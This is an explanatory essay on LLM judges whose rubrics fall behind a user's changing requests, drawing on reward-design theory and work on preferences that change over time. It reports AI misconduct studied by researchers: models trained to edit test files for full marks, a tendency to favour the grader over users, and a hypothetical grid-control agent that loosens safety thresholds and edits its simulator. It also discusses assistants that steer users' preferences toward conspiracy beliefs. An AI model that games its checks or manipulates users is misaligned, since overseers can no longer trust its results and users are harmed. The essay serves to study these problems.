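Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks where editing the test files earned full marks. The average gap on one coding style rose from 33 to 86 points for gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. The documents never mentioned test files, so the models seem to have learned something broader than how to edit them.

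### What this suggests about an outdated judge

If a policy can tell that an outdated judge's criteria differ from the user's request, each reward for following the criteria also trains it to attend to the judge rather than the user. It could then do the same on tasks that have nothing to do with pricing sections. In a product such as Outcomes, the policy wouldn't have to guess what the judge checks, because the grader's feedback lists what is missing.

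Correcting the judge later might hide this habit without removing it. When the judge is up to date, a reward-seeking policy will drop the pricing section if the user asks, just as a policy that aims to follow the request would. The two will behave differently only when the criteria next fall behind, or when the reward-seeking policy mistakes current criteria for outdated ones. A developer who tests the policy only with an up-to-date judge would see no difference.

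But this is an extrapolation. Nobody in the o3 experiments changed a request, and the "users" were a worldwide community of programmers described in the documents, not a person giving instructions in the conversation. The honesty test set the grader against OpenAI's leadership and didn't involve users' wishes. A direct instruction to drop a section may well have a stronger effect than a belief about what programmers like. Keeping a section the user originally asked for is also a much less blatant way to earn a reward than editing test files, so the policy may not detect that anything is wrong.

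A closer experiment would train two copies of a model on conversations with withdrawn requests, grading one against updated criteria and the other against the original criteria, and then measure the gap in both. If the gap grew only in the copy graded against the original criteria, the outdated criteria would be the likely cause. The o3 result can't show this because it has no comparison run with a different grader.

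The evidence that the gap grows over training comes from one run of one model family, mostly on short coding tasks. Højmark and colleagues needed many attempts to make the method reliable, and they didn't broadly check whether the fine-tuning changed anything besides the intended beliefs. They also tested the method on a model they had trained to please users. In three of four evaluations, that model still slightly favoured the grader over users, which they attribute to weak training. If the documents themselves favour the grader, the size of any single gap is doubtful, though a constant bias wouldn't explain why the gap grew from one checkpoint to the next.

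## Fixed objectives and the reward design problem

A judge with an outdated checklist is one case of an older problem, in which an agent optimizes a stated objective that only partly matches what someone wants. Researchers have shown mathematically when optimizing such a proxy does harm and when updating it helps. Nearly all these results assume that the true objective stays the same, so they apply much better when a user clarifies a goal than when the goal itself changes.

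### Choosing a proxy objective

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward, and a reward function sets how much reward each situation brings. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, ask where that function should come from. They start with a measure $F$ of how well the agent has done, a range of environments $E$ in which it might have to work, and a set of reward functions $\hat r$ that it could learn from. The best reward function is the one whose optimization leads to the highest average $F$:

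$$\hat r_{\text{best}} = \arg\max_{\hat r}\; \mathbb{E}_{E}\big[F(h(\hat r, E))\big]$$

Here $h(\hat r, E)$ is the history of everything the agent does in environment $E$ while it learns from $\hat r$. Singh and colleagues had evolution in mind, so their $F$ is biological fitness. In *Strong Mitigation*, Bratman, Singh and colleagues describe an agent's designer as making the same choice. This is the reward design problem, in which a designer picks a proxy objective so that optimizing it serves the true one.

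The best proxy need not resemble the true objective. In one experiment, a simulated animal lives on a small grid with food and water in different corners. Its fitness rises by one at each step when it isn't hungry. Water adds nothing to fitness, but a thirsty animal can't eat. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions, and every one that beat the best purely fitness-based reward penalized thirst. The ideal penalty was only 0.04 on a scale from −1 to 1. Some reward functions made avoiding thirst so valuable that the animal ate too little.

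The problem carries over to LLM judges as follows:

| Reward design | LLM judge |
|---|---|
| True objective | What the user wants from the report |
| Designer | Whoever writes the rubric: the user, a developer or a model |
| Proxy objective | The score the judge gives with that rubric |
| Agent | The policy |
| Environments | The tasks and conversations the policy works on |

Some developers already describe rubric writing as reward design. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) uses a template that describes the model as a rubric generator for "reinforcement-learning reward design" and instructs it to split each prompt into criteria that a judge can check one at a time.

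### Why the proxy is incomplete

Even a carefully written rubric can be incomplete. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, argue that incompleteness is routine and largely unavoidable, because the same is true of contracts between people. A complete contract would set the reward for every action in every possible situation. Even "deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday and I'll pay you $200" is incomplete, because it doesn't cover a hurricane that destroys the crop, or rotten peas.

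Some gaps in contracts exist because nobody thought of the situation, or because anticipating it would have taken too much effort. Others concern things that a court couldn't verify. People also leave gaps on purpose when they expect to know more later. They may plan to renegotiate, or to let a third party such as a court fill the gap if a dispute arises. Similarly, a user who says "start with these four requirements and we'll see" is planning to renegotiate, and a developer who gives an LLM judge the criterion "does what the user wants" is relying on the judge, as a third party, to fill the gaps.

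A response can violate a requirement missing from the rubric without losing any reward (*RubricArmor*, 2026). But adding criteria that are easy to check doesn't necessarily help. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield borrow a result from economics about agents with several tasks, only some of which are measurable. Paying teachers by test scores leads them to spend more time on test preparation and less on creative problem-solving, so a fixed salary may work better. Similarly, a rubric that gives many points for headings and word counts can make a report worse if nobody can reliably score the analysis. The medical model described earlier, which collected easy points while missing the key decision, fits this pattern.

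Human contracts work despite their gaps because they come with implied terms. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare a robot that earns reward for moving boxes with a person paid for the same job. If a vase appears in the way, the robot knocks it over, because its reward doesn't depend on the vase. The person walks around it, knowing that breaking things has consequences even if the contract doesn't list them. A general rule against disturbing anything can't replace this knowledge, because the vase may not matter if the boxes hold urgently needed medical equipment.

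### What happens when an agent optimizes part of the objective

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models what happens when an objective leaves out things a person cares about. The person cares about $L$ attributes, and their utility $U$ rises with each one. The proxy includes only $J$ of these attributes, where $J < L$. Resources are limited, so only states $s$ with $C(s) \le 0$ are possible, where $C$ also rises with every attribute. Each attribute $i$ has a lowest possible value, $b_i$. The agent keeps increasing the proxy's value for as long as it can, and the proxy is its only connection to what the person wants.

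Their Theorem 2 gives the condition under which fully optimizing a proxy is certain to end badly. For every utility level $u$, the set of possible states with utility at least $u$ must be compact, which roughly means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than $u$. Then for any $u$, however low, any continuous proxy that strictly increases in the $J$ attributes it names, and any unnamed attribute $k$, there is a threshold $B$ such that if $b_k < B$, fully optimizing the proxy drives utility down to $u$ or lower. Conversely, without compactness, the guarantee fails for some proxy.

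This happens because the agent eventually runs out of spare resources. It can then raise the attributes named in the proxy only by taking resources from the unnamed ones, and at some point the loss outweighs the gain. The agent can't determine from the proxy when it has reached that point.

A small case shows the turning point. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use a recommendation system with four attributes, a utility of $A + B + C + D$, and a limit of 100 on the sum of their squares. The same arithmetic can describe a report. Let $A$ and $B$ be the depth of its figures and of its comparison with rivals, let $C$ and $D$ be its readability and focus, and let the limit stand for the reader's attention. Suppose that no attribute can fall below 0 and that the first draft is at (1, 1, 7, 7), so it is clear but thin. The user asks for more depth, and the judge scores $A + B$. One path the agent could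 take raises $A$ and $B$ together while lowering $C$ and $D$ together:

| Draft (A, B, C, D) | Proxy, A + B | True utility | Sensitivity of A and B | Sensitivity of C and D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 7, 7) | 2 | 16 | 0.50 | 0.07 |
| (3, 3, 6.40, 6.40) | 6 | 18.8 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| (5, 5, 5, 5) | 10 | 20 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| (6, 6, 3.74, 3.74) | 12 | 19.5 | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| (7, 7, 1, 1) | 14 | 16 | 0.07 | 0.50 |
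| (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0) | 14.1 | 14.1 | 0.07 | no upper limit |

For the first half of the path, the judge's score and the user's utility rise together, so the score looks like a good proxy. After 20, the score keeps rising while utility falls. The last step adds about 0.14 to the score and lowers utility by almost 2 points, leaving the report worse than the first draft. The loss stops at 14.1 only because no attribute can fall below 0. Theorem 2 guarantees unlimited losses only when an unnamed attribute can fall without limit.

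The last two columns show when to drop the proxy. The *sensitivity* of an attribute is the utility gained per unit of resource spent on it:

$$\frac{\partial U / \partial s_i}{\partial C / \partial s_i} = \frac{1}{2 s_i}$$

At the start, the agent adds seven times as much utility by using a unit of the reader's attention for depth as by using it for readability, so $A + B$ is the right pair to name. At (5, 5, 5, 5), all four sensitivities equal 0.10, so no trade can improve the report further, and the user should withdraw the request for more depth.

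### A new request with the same objective

The user's utility in this example is $A + B + C + D$ throughout, but someone reading the conversation would see the user ask for more detail and later tell the agent to stop adding it. This could count as a change of objective under Tack and colleagues' scheme, which ignores why a user changes a request. In the model, only the best proxy has changed, because the draft has changed.

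The distinction affects how a program should repair the rubric. Suppose the agent overshoots to (6, 6, 3.74, 3.74) and the user says "this needs to be easier to read". If the program replaces the old criteria with $C + D$, the agent first returns to (5, 5, 5, 5), then keeps going until the report is perfectly readable and has no depth, which again gives a utility of 14.1. The program should have kept depth in the rubric and corrected the balance. If the user had stopped caring about depth, the shallow report would be the right answer. The user could send the same message in both cases, so the judge or the agent may have to ask whether depth still matters.

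Requests also change when the user finds a different means to the same end. Say the user wanted a pricing section so that the board could compare offers, but drops it because a colleague is presenting the prices separately. The board's needs haven't changed. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, show how badly an agent can perform when a proxy reward gives credit for the means. In their example, an agent has to pass through an intermediate state, where it loses 1 point per step, to reach a goal worth $M$ points. It then returns to an ordinary state, where it earns no points and which takes a long time to leave.

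Suppose $M$ is 100 and leaving the ordinary state takes 100 steps on average. Repeating the full cycle earns about 1 point per step. Now suppose the proxy gives 5 points for being in the intermediate state, as a reward for progress. An agent can earn 5 proxy points per step by waiting there, so it never goes on to the goal. The true result is −1 per step, the lowest possible. Marklund and colleagues also prove that a standard way of learning rewards from people's choices can make this mistake, because people choose partly with later benefits in mind.

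Singh and colleagues' animal did better with a small reward for a means to its goal, so rewarding means isn't always wrong. But a criterion that rewards a means should lapse when it no longer serves its purpose. A developer could make that easier by storing the purpose with the criterion, as in "has a pricing section, so that the board can compare offers".

### When regular updates guarantee improvement

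In the second half of their paper, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell let the person replace the proxy or switch the agent off at regular intervals. This alone guarantees nothing, because some agents could gain a little of an attribute the proxy includes by destroying a huge amount of one it omits. The safest plan against such an agent is to switch it off immediately.

They therefore assume that the agent is efficient, meaning that it lowers an unnamed attribute only as far as needed to raise the named ones. They also assume that utility is concave and the resource limit convex, so that each extra unit of an attribute adds no more benefit than the one before and uses at least as many resources. Under these conditions, if the proxy names the $J$ attributes with strictly the highest sensitivities, any efficient increase in the proxy also raises true utility, as long as the state stays close enough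 to where it started. If the agent moves slowly enough to stay in that neighbourhood until the next update, the person can repeat the process and gain utility each time. The guarantee no longer holds when the top $J + 1$ sensitivities are equal, as they are at (5, 5, 5, 5).

The speed condition matters most for an agent that works while its user is doing something else. Suppose the agent raises $A$ and $B$ by 0.5 per minute each, and the user reads the draft every three minutes. At the third reading the draft is just past the peak, with a utility of 19.9, so the delay has barely reduced utility. An agent four times as fast reaches (7, 7, 1, 1) before the first reading, so the draft has gained utility and lost all of that gain before the user sees it.

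A different kind of proxy removes the need for speed limits. If the agent can hold every unnamed attribute constant, the person can name the most and least sensitive attributes and let the agent trade between them. In the example, the user could name $A$ and $C$, which takes the draft from (1, 1, 7, 7) to (5, 1, 5, 7) and utility from 16 to 18. Naming $B$ and $D$ next takes utility to 20. The agent can fully optimize each of these proxies without overshooting. Naming $A$ and $B$ would achieve nothing, because the other two attributes would take up almost all of the reader's attention and the agent couldn't change them. An instruction like "Add depth to the figures, cut readability if you must, and leave everything else alone" is unusual, but it's safer than "add depth".

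All of this depends on the person knowing which attributes matter most at each moment. The studies of criteria drift suggest that people often learn this by reading drafts, which is a reason to update often but also to doubt that each update will be right.

### Treating the proxy as evidence

An agent could treat its proxy reward as evidence of the intended objective instead of waiting for a corrected proxy. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) starts from the observation that designers write a reward with particular situations in mind. The reward is likely to produce good behaviour in those situations but may be uninformative elsewhere.

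Let $\tilde w$ be the weights the designer wrote, $\tilde M$ the environment they had in mind, and $w$ a guess at the true weights. The agent works out how it would behave in $\tilde M$ if it followed $\tilde w$, and summarizes that behaviour as a list of average features $\tilde\phi$, such as time spent on grass. The probability that $w$ is correct is then

$$P(w \mid \tilde w, \tilde M) \;\propto\; \frac{\exp(\beta\, w^{\top}\tilde\phi)}{\tilde Z(w)}\, P(w)$$

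$P(w)$ is the agent's belief before it sees the proxy. The numerator is large if the proxy produces behaviour that would be good under $w$. $\beta$ measures how skilled the designer is at choosing proxies. $\tilde Z(w)$ sums the same quantity over all the proxies the designer could have written, so that a value of $w$ under which every proxy looks good gains no advantage.

In the main example, Alice programs a robot to reach a target and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She doesn't think about lava, and her training map contains none, so the robot would behave the same way on that map however she felt about lava. The formula therefore leaves the robot as uncertain about lava as it was at the start. When the robot encounters lava, it plans for the worst of several plausible guesses about what Alice wants, and goes around it.

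Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this on simulated maps with 5% lava. In the harder versions, the robot had no lava detector and saw only 50 numbers describing each square. Robots that inferred the true reward entered lava less often than robots that took the proxy literally, both when the proxy left lava out and when two sensors that had always agreed in training gave different readings. Performance was worse when a classifier had first sorted each square into dirt, grass or target, because some lava squares then looked like targets. The experiment also used a simulated designer that made only simple errors, rather than rewards written by people.

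A judge could treat a rubric the same way. If every draft so far has used public figures, a rubric that doesn't mention confidential ones is no evidence that the user would accept them. The judge could flag the first draft that contains confidential figures instead of giving it full marks. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that worst-case planning makes the robot avoid an unexpected pot of gold as carefully as it avoids lava. A judge that planned this way would mark down every welcome surprise. The researchers expect that asking the designer follow-up questions would work better.

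A newer method, *GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026), uses a language model to infer what a person intends. For example, when a robot sees someone put a paintbrush in a bag, the language model compares this with behaviour the person didn't choose and infers a purpose, such as "pack art supplies". If modelling clay turns up later, the robot treats it like the paintbrush, using the reward function it has already learned. In four simulated tasks with more than 50 new objects, this worked better than matching objects by appearance or name, which would pair a paintbrush with a scrubber or a toothbrush. The method still assumes that the purpose doesn't change. If the person switches to setting aside painting supplies, the clay should stay out of the bag, and the robot needs to infer the purpose again.

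### One proxy for each environment

Writing one reward that works everywhere is hard because a fix for one situation often breaks another. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, let designers write a separate reward for each environment and then infer the common objective behind them. With $N$ environments, the formula multiplies the evidence from each proxy:

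$$P(\theta \mid \tilde\theta_{1:N}, \tilde M_{1:N}) \;\propto\; P(\theta)\prod_{i=1}^{N} P(\tilde\theta_i \mid \theta, \tilde M_i)$$

Here $\theta$ is the true objective and $\tilde\theta_i$ is the proxy for environment $\tilde M_i$. The natural counterpart for LLM judges is to write one rubric per task, since a medical question and a company report need different criteria even if one person cares about accuracy in both.

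Ratner and colleagues tested the method on 30 people who set rewards for navigating grid maps and 60 who did so for a robot arm moving near a person and a vase. Everyone set the weights with sliders, once separately for each environment and once for all environments together. Averaged over the two studies, separate design took 51% less time, and the resulting rewards lost 70% less value in new environments. Participants also found it much easier, and on the grid maps their average rating for ease of use rose from 2.35 to 5.49.

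In further experiments, separate design did best when each environment contained three or four of the five relevant features. When every environment contained all five, it was about as good as joint design, because each small problem was then as hard as the whole. This suggests that per-task rubrics help most when each task involves only some of what the user cares about. The time saving was clear with five environments but not with three, seven or nine.

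The studies don't show how well people express their own wishes, because participants saw the ideal path and only had to find weights that reproduced it. Per-task rubrics also usually lack the second half of the method, because developers use each rubric for its own task and seldom combine the rubrics to learn what the user wants in general.

### When the true objective moves

Both formulas treat every proxy as evidence about a single, unchanging objective. If the objective changes halfway through, the old proxies keep voting.

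Suppose three successive versions of a rubric include a pricing section, and each makes it nine times as likely that the user wants one. Then the user says to drop it, which is strong evidence, 99 to 1, that they don't. If the two possibilities were equally likely at the start, multiplying gives odds of

$$\frac{9 \times 9 \times 9}{99} \approx 7.4 \text{ to } 1$$

in favour of the pricing section. A program that reasons this way is 88% sure that the user still wants a section they have just told it to remove.

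The standard remedy in statistics is to let the objective $\theta_t$ change between one message and the next:

$$P(\theta_t \mid \tilde\theta_{1:t}) \;\propto\; P(\tilde\theta_t \mid \theta_t)\sum_{\theta_{t-1}} P(\theta_t \mid \theta_{t-1})\,P(\theta_{t-1} \mid \tilde\theta_{1:t-1})$$

If the user has a 10% chance of changing their mind between versions, the same four pieces of evidence leave only a 7% probability that they want the section. Older evidence now counts for less, as it should. But someone has to choose the 10% figure, and the right value surely differs between a passing preference for euros and a legal requirement. The formula also tracks the user's current preferences, including any the agent talked them into.

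Ratner and colleagues assume that the proxies are independent, with each depending only on the true objective and its own environment. That assumption fails here too, because a user who revises a rubric has read the agent's last draft and often keeps the old wording where nothing seems wrong. Three versions that all contain the pricing section may therefore reflect a single decision copied twice, and a program that counts them as three decisions will be too confident.

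### How much a fixed objective would have to specify

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (March 2026), Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy ask how much information a designer would have to provide for a very capable agent to pursue a fixed objective safely. They consider objectives that depend only on outcomes, not on how the agent reaches them. Their example is a coding agent that manages an energy grid and earns reward for fewer outages and for passing simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds, then edits the simulator so that the tests still pass.

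They define catastrophe by comparison with two baselines. $V_0$ is the best expected result from a policy that knows nothing about the world or what the designer wants. Such a policy, such as an untrained robot that falls over, is useless but mostly harmless. $\overline V$ is the best expected result from an agent that knows the world well but optimizes a reward unrelated to what the designer wants. In the situations they consider, $\overline V$ is far lower than $V_0$. A result is catastrophic if it falls below a threshold $V^{\dagger}$ between the two.

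Theorem 1 gives a lower bound on the information, in bits, that the proxy $\hat r$ must contain about the true reward $r^*$ to stay above that threshold:

$$I(r^*;\hat r) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\sup_o p_{\text{att}}(o)}\; d_{\text{KL}}\big(\text{Bern}(V^{\dagger})\,\|\,\text{Bern}(\overline V + \overline\sigma/2)\big)$$

The first factor depends on $p_{\text{att}}(o)$, the average chance that a capable agent can bring about a particular outcome $o$ if it tries. When that chance is small, the designer needs a long list of safe outcomes, because any given one will probably be out of reach. The second factor measures how far the threshold is above what an uninformed reward achieves, where $\overline\sigma$ is the standard deviation of that result.

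For example, with a threshold of 0.5 and an uninformed reward of 0.01, the second factor is about 2.3 bits. If no outcome is attainable more than one time in a million, the designer has to provide at least 2.3 million bits, or roughly 290 kilobytes. By comparison, ten criteria of 100 characters each take up one kilobyte. Marklund and colleagues consider far larger numbers for the coding agent, where describing one outcome might take terabytes and the list might include millions or billions of outcomes.

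The bound depends on strong assumptions. Theorem 1 requires the rewards of different outcomes to be independent, so learning that one report is good provides no information about a nearly identical one. Theorem 2 allows groups of outcomes with equal rewards, but Marklund and colleagues argue that this may not help much, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable in the same circumstances. That is plausible for an energy grid but much less so for a two-page report, because a capable agent can nearly always write some version with the right sections. If the user is happy with any such version, the first factor is close to 1 and the requirement shrinks to a few bits.

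They also prove that a limited agent can do well with a poor objective. For any amount of information, however small, there is a proxy and a level of optimization that together beat $V_0$, as long as some of the best uninformed policies sometimes turn out better than others. They call this Goldilocks' Law. The theorem supports the common practice of keeping a trained model close to its starting point or stopping training early, though it doesn't give developers a way to find the right level of optimization.

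The most relevant assumption when a user changes a request is that the designer specifies the reward once, before the agent learns about its environment. Formally, $\hat r$ depends on the environment only through $r^*$. A user who reads a draft, notices a problem and edits the rubric breaks that condition, because the new rubric contains information about what the agent did. Marklund and colleagues expect continual updating to help but leave open when it can prevent a catastrophe. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell partly answer that question with a guarantee for a simpler model, in which the agent is efficient and slow.

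### Where the analogy with LLM judges fails

Most rubric criteria are yes-or-no questions, so an agent gains nothing by going further once the answer is yes. The proxies in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem, by contrast, must keep rising. A checklist item such as "compares three rivals" doesn't push an agent to compare three hundred, whereas "more depth" has no natural stopping point. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026), which studies how success on a proxy relates to success on the true objective, also gives each proxy a threshold at which it counts as satisfied. A rubric protects less against excessive optimization when the judge gives a rating from 1 to 10, or when qualities with no upper limit, such as length, sway the judge.

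Their model also assumes that more of every attribute is always better. When a user decides they want the pricing section gone, an attribute that was good becomes bad, and the designer can't express that by choosing which existing attributes to name. The designer has to reverse the criterion by defining a new attribute, the absence of a pricing section.

The agent in the theory has no information about the person except the proxy. A language model also receives the user's messages, and both it and the judge have learned much about what people usually want. They can supply many of the implied terms that Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield found missing in robots, and can predict that most users would object to a broken vase. The information in a proxy therefore includes what the judge learned in training as well as the kilobyte of criteria. This makes an incomplete rubric less dangerous than the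 theory suggests, as long as the policy still uses its information about the user. Training can make it do so less, for example when the policy learns to produce whatever its grader scores highly.

The judge itself is missing from most of the theory, in which the agent optimizes exactly the function that the designer wrote. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a judge's score $J$ as the true reward plus bias plus random noise:

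$$J = r_{\text{true}} + B + \epsilon$$

This assumes that the rubric asks for the right thing. If the user has changed the request and the rubric hasn't caught up, the judge measures the old objective, and the score has another error term:

$$J = r_{\text{true}} + (r_{\text{old}} - r_{\text{true}}) + B + \epsilon$$

A better judge would reduce $B$ and $\epsilon$ but would not change the term in brackets. Because of that term, even a flawless judge gives the correct draft of the company report 0.74 and the outdated one 1.00.

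The theorems about overoptimization also describe what happens in the limit. An agent that revises a report three times puts little optimization pressure on its rubric, whereas training puts a lot. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) observes that a rubric score is exploitable because it is a fixed proxy, and proposes randomly omitting some criteria each time the judge scores a group of answers. This makes any single loophole less reliable, but it would only slow the damage from a stale criterion. In the earlier group of four drafts, the one that ignored the user had an advantage of 1.73. If the judge applied the pricing criterion 70% of the time and the drafts tied whenever it didn't, the average advantage would fall to 1.21, and training would still reward the draft with the unwanted section.

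## Which of a user's successive preferences should count

Alice has health problems and asks her AI assistant to help her eat better. She expects to ask for unhealthy food at some point, and tells the assistant to refuse when she does. Later, she asks it to disregard all that and order her some fast food. An LLM judge scoring the assistant's reply has to decide which instruction counts. The assistant should place the order if the latest one does, and refuse if the first one does.

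*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) uses this example to show that following the latest instruction means choosing one version of Alice over another, so it is not a neutral default. A criterion such as "the report contains the sections the user most recently asked for" involves the same choice.

In a second version of the story, developers have trained the assistant to maximize Alice's future satisfaction. It has learned that soothing her worries about her health works better than reminding her to eat well. Alice ends up eating badly and is truly content. A judge that applies her current wishes would give the assistant full marks, though the Alice who first asked for help would be horrified. Correcting a proxy for a fixed objective doesn't help here, because the assistant has changed the true objective.

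### Preferences as part of the environment

Reinforcement learning usually describes a task as a Markov decision process, which consists of situations, actions, the probabilities of moving between situations, and one reward function. Carroll and colleagues replace the single reward function with a family of them, and call the result a *dynamic-reward Markov decision process*:

$$M = \langle S, \Theta, A, \mathcal{T}, R_\theta \rangle$$

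$S$ is the set of situations and $A$ is the set of actions. Each $\theta$ in $\Theta$ is a cognitive state the user could be in, which includes their preferences and anything else that affects their ratings, such as beliefs and moods. $R_\theta(s, a, s')$ is the rating the user would give a step while in state $\theta$. The transition function $\mathcal{T}(s', \theta' \mid s, \theta, a)$ gives the joint probability of the next situation and the next cognitive state, so one action can change both the report and what the user wants from it.

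A person in one cognitive state can rate steps that happen while they are in another. Alice can say today what she thinks of an order she might place next month. A task is *normatively ambiguous* if no policy is optimal by the lights of every cognitive state the person could reach:

$$\nexists\, \pi \ \text{ such that } \ \pi \in \arg\max_{\pi'} \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}\Big[\sum_t R_\theta(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\Big] \ \text{ for all } \theta \in \Theta$$

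Most ambiguity of this kind is harmless. For example, if a user wanted a pricing section and then didn't, the report is normatively ambiguous because no single draft is best under both preferences. The definition may also count too many changes. It includes someone turning down breakfast because they have just eaten, even though their values haven't changed. Carroll and colleagues agree that such cases probably shouldn't count, but current methods of learning rewards from people can't reliably distinguish them from real changes.

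### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the main example, an AI system decides at each step whether to show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Showing them makes him a conspiracy theorist, or keeps him one. Leaving him alone returns him to his natural state. The two Bobs rate the system's actions like this:

| | Leave Bob alone | Show him conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob | 10 | −100 |
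| Conspiracy theorist Bob | −100 | 100 |

Suppose the system maximizes *real-time reward*, in which Bob rates each step according to the preferences he has at that step:

$$U_{\text{RT}} = R_{\theta_0}(s_0, a_0, s_1) + R_{\theta_1}(s_1, a_1, s_2) + \dots + R_{\theta_{H-1}}(s_{H-1}, a_{H-1}, s_H)$$

The first conspiracy theory scores −100 because Bob still has his natural preferences. Each later one scores 100 because he now likes them. Over $H$ steps, showing him conspiracy theories every time earns $-100 + 100(H-1)$, while leaving him alone earns $10H$. With two steps, showing them earns 0 and leaving him alone earns 20, so the system leaves him alone. With three steps, the totals are 100 and 30, and influencing Bob earns more for any horizon above two.

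The alternatives are to use $\theta_0$, Bob's preferences at the start, for every step (*initial reward*), or $\theta_H$, his preferences at the end (*final reward*). Over three steps, the totals are:

| Objective | Leave Bob alone | Show him conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | 30 | 100 |
| Initial reward | 30 | −300 |
| Final reward | 30 | 300 |

Final reward is the most permissive, because nobody ever asks natural Bob. It favours influence even with a single step, by 100 to 10.

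Initial reward looks safe in this table only because Bob starts in his natural state. If he starts as a conspiracy theorist, the best policy by this measure is to keep feeding him conspiracy theories. If he recovered by chance, the system would ignore his new wishes and convert him back. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*. Relearning Bob's preferences every few months might not help, because if the system had kept him a conspiracy theorist, he would state the same preferences again.

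Optimizing for initial reward can also lead an assistant to push someone away from the preferences it is trying to serve. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that serves his original ambition persuades him to become a poet and keeps him at it, even though he rates every step at −10.

A defender of real-time reward who argues that converting Bob is best if the numbers are right has to add up ratings from different Bobs as if they were on one scale. Adding them up also invites what Carroll and colleagues call strategic voting. Natural Bob could protect himself over 100 steps by rating the first conspiracy theory below −8,900 instead of −100. The other Bob could then raise his own ratings, and the two could keep responding to each other without end.

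Maximizing real-time reward can favor an action that both versions of a person reject. For example, a person's first self might rate being left alone at 5 and being influenced at 0, while the self produced by influence rates them at 25 and 20. Both selves prefer to be left alone. If the current self rates each step, leaving the person alone for three steps earns 15, but influencing them twice and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45, because the second self gives higher ratings.

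### Three rules for scoring earlier work

Each of these objectives corresponds to a rule for an LLM judge whose criteria have changed. The judge can score each piece of work by the criteria in force when it was produced, score everything by the first criteria, or score everything by the last.

In the company report, suppose that the agent writes two drafts with a pricing section, the user withdraws the section, and the third draft leaves it out. The last rubric includes "has no pricing section" with a weight of 0.9, as in the earlier example. If the drafts meet all the other criteria, the scores are:

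| Rule | Draft 1 | Draft 2 | Draft 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria then in force (real-time) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| First rubric (initial) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.74 |
| Last rubric (final) | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.00 |

When a user's preferences change without manipulation, which ones should count depends on what the score is for. The last rubric is right for choosing a draft to deliver, while the criteria that applied at each step are right for training the agent or checking whether it followed instructions.

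Although the first rubric is wrong for both purposes, it suits evaluation against a fixed brief. A team comparing several agents may want to score them all against the same original request, and a client may want to know how far the work has departed from the contract.

After a reveal, the last rubric is also the better measure of how useful the early drafts were, but it shouldn't lower the agent's reward for those drafts.

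Developers may choose a rule without noticing, through the way they collect feedback. Carroll and colleagues point out that if users rate each reply as it arrives, training on the sum of the ratings approximates real-time reward, and if users rate the whole conversation when it ends, training approximates final reward. Fitting a reward model to what users want at the outset, then using it to train an agent over long conversations, approximates initial reward. These correspondences are loose, partly because they assume that the system can tell the user's state from the conversation. By the same reasoning, a judge that applies the user's final requirements to an entire finished transcript is optimizing final reward, the objective most open to influence.

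### Five other objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. The table shows what each recommends for Bob, starting from his natural state, and for Derek, starting from his wish to be a poet.

| Objective | Whose preferences rate each step | Bob | Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person's at that step | Influence | Leave alone |
| Final | The person's at the end | Influence | Influence |
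| Initial | The person's at the start | Leave alone | Influence |
| Natural shifts | Those the person would have had without the AI | Leave alone | Influence |
| Constrained real-time | The person's at that step, with influence ruled out | Leave alone | Leave alone |
| Myopic | The person's now, looking one step ahead | Leave alone | Influence |
| Privileged | One set that the designer considers correct | Depends on the set | Depends on the set |
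| ParetoUD | Every set the person could come to have | Leave alone | Leave alone |

Optimizing only one step ahead removes the incentive to convert Bob, because the benefit comes later. It doesn't remove the incentive for influence that works immediately, such as clickbait, which gets a click but makes the user trust the system less afterwards.

ParetoUD, the researchers' own proposal, allows a policy only if every version of the person rates it at least as highly as inaction. Among those policies, it picks one that can't be improved on for one version without being worse for another. It can still favor action. For example, Taylor is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher, and every version of Taylor considers staying stuck the worst outcome, so ParetoUD recommends encouraging either career.

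Agreement like that is rare, and Kanwal and Tran (2026) object in *Constructive Alignment* that ParetoUD would often recommend doing nothing. This would be a severe problem for an LLM judge. If the agent deletes the pricing section at the user's request, the new draft scores 0.74 by the user's earlier preferences and the old one scores 1.00, so ParetoUD would forbid the agent from carrying out an ordinary retraction.

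### Why the scores can't settle it

Diana is tired and scrolling on her sofa. Her AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. While tired, she rates a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once she is energized, she rates a nudge at 100 and being left alone at −100, even for times when she will be tired again.

These ratings are identical to Bob's. Many people would nudge Diana, though some would call it paternalistic, and hardly anyone would convert Bob. If those intuitions are right, an objective that takes only the ratings as input will be wrong about either Diana or Bob, because it has to treat them alike.

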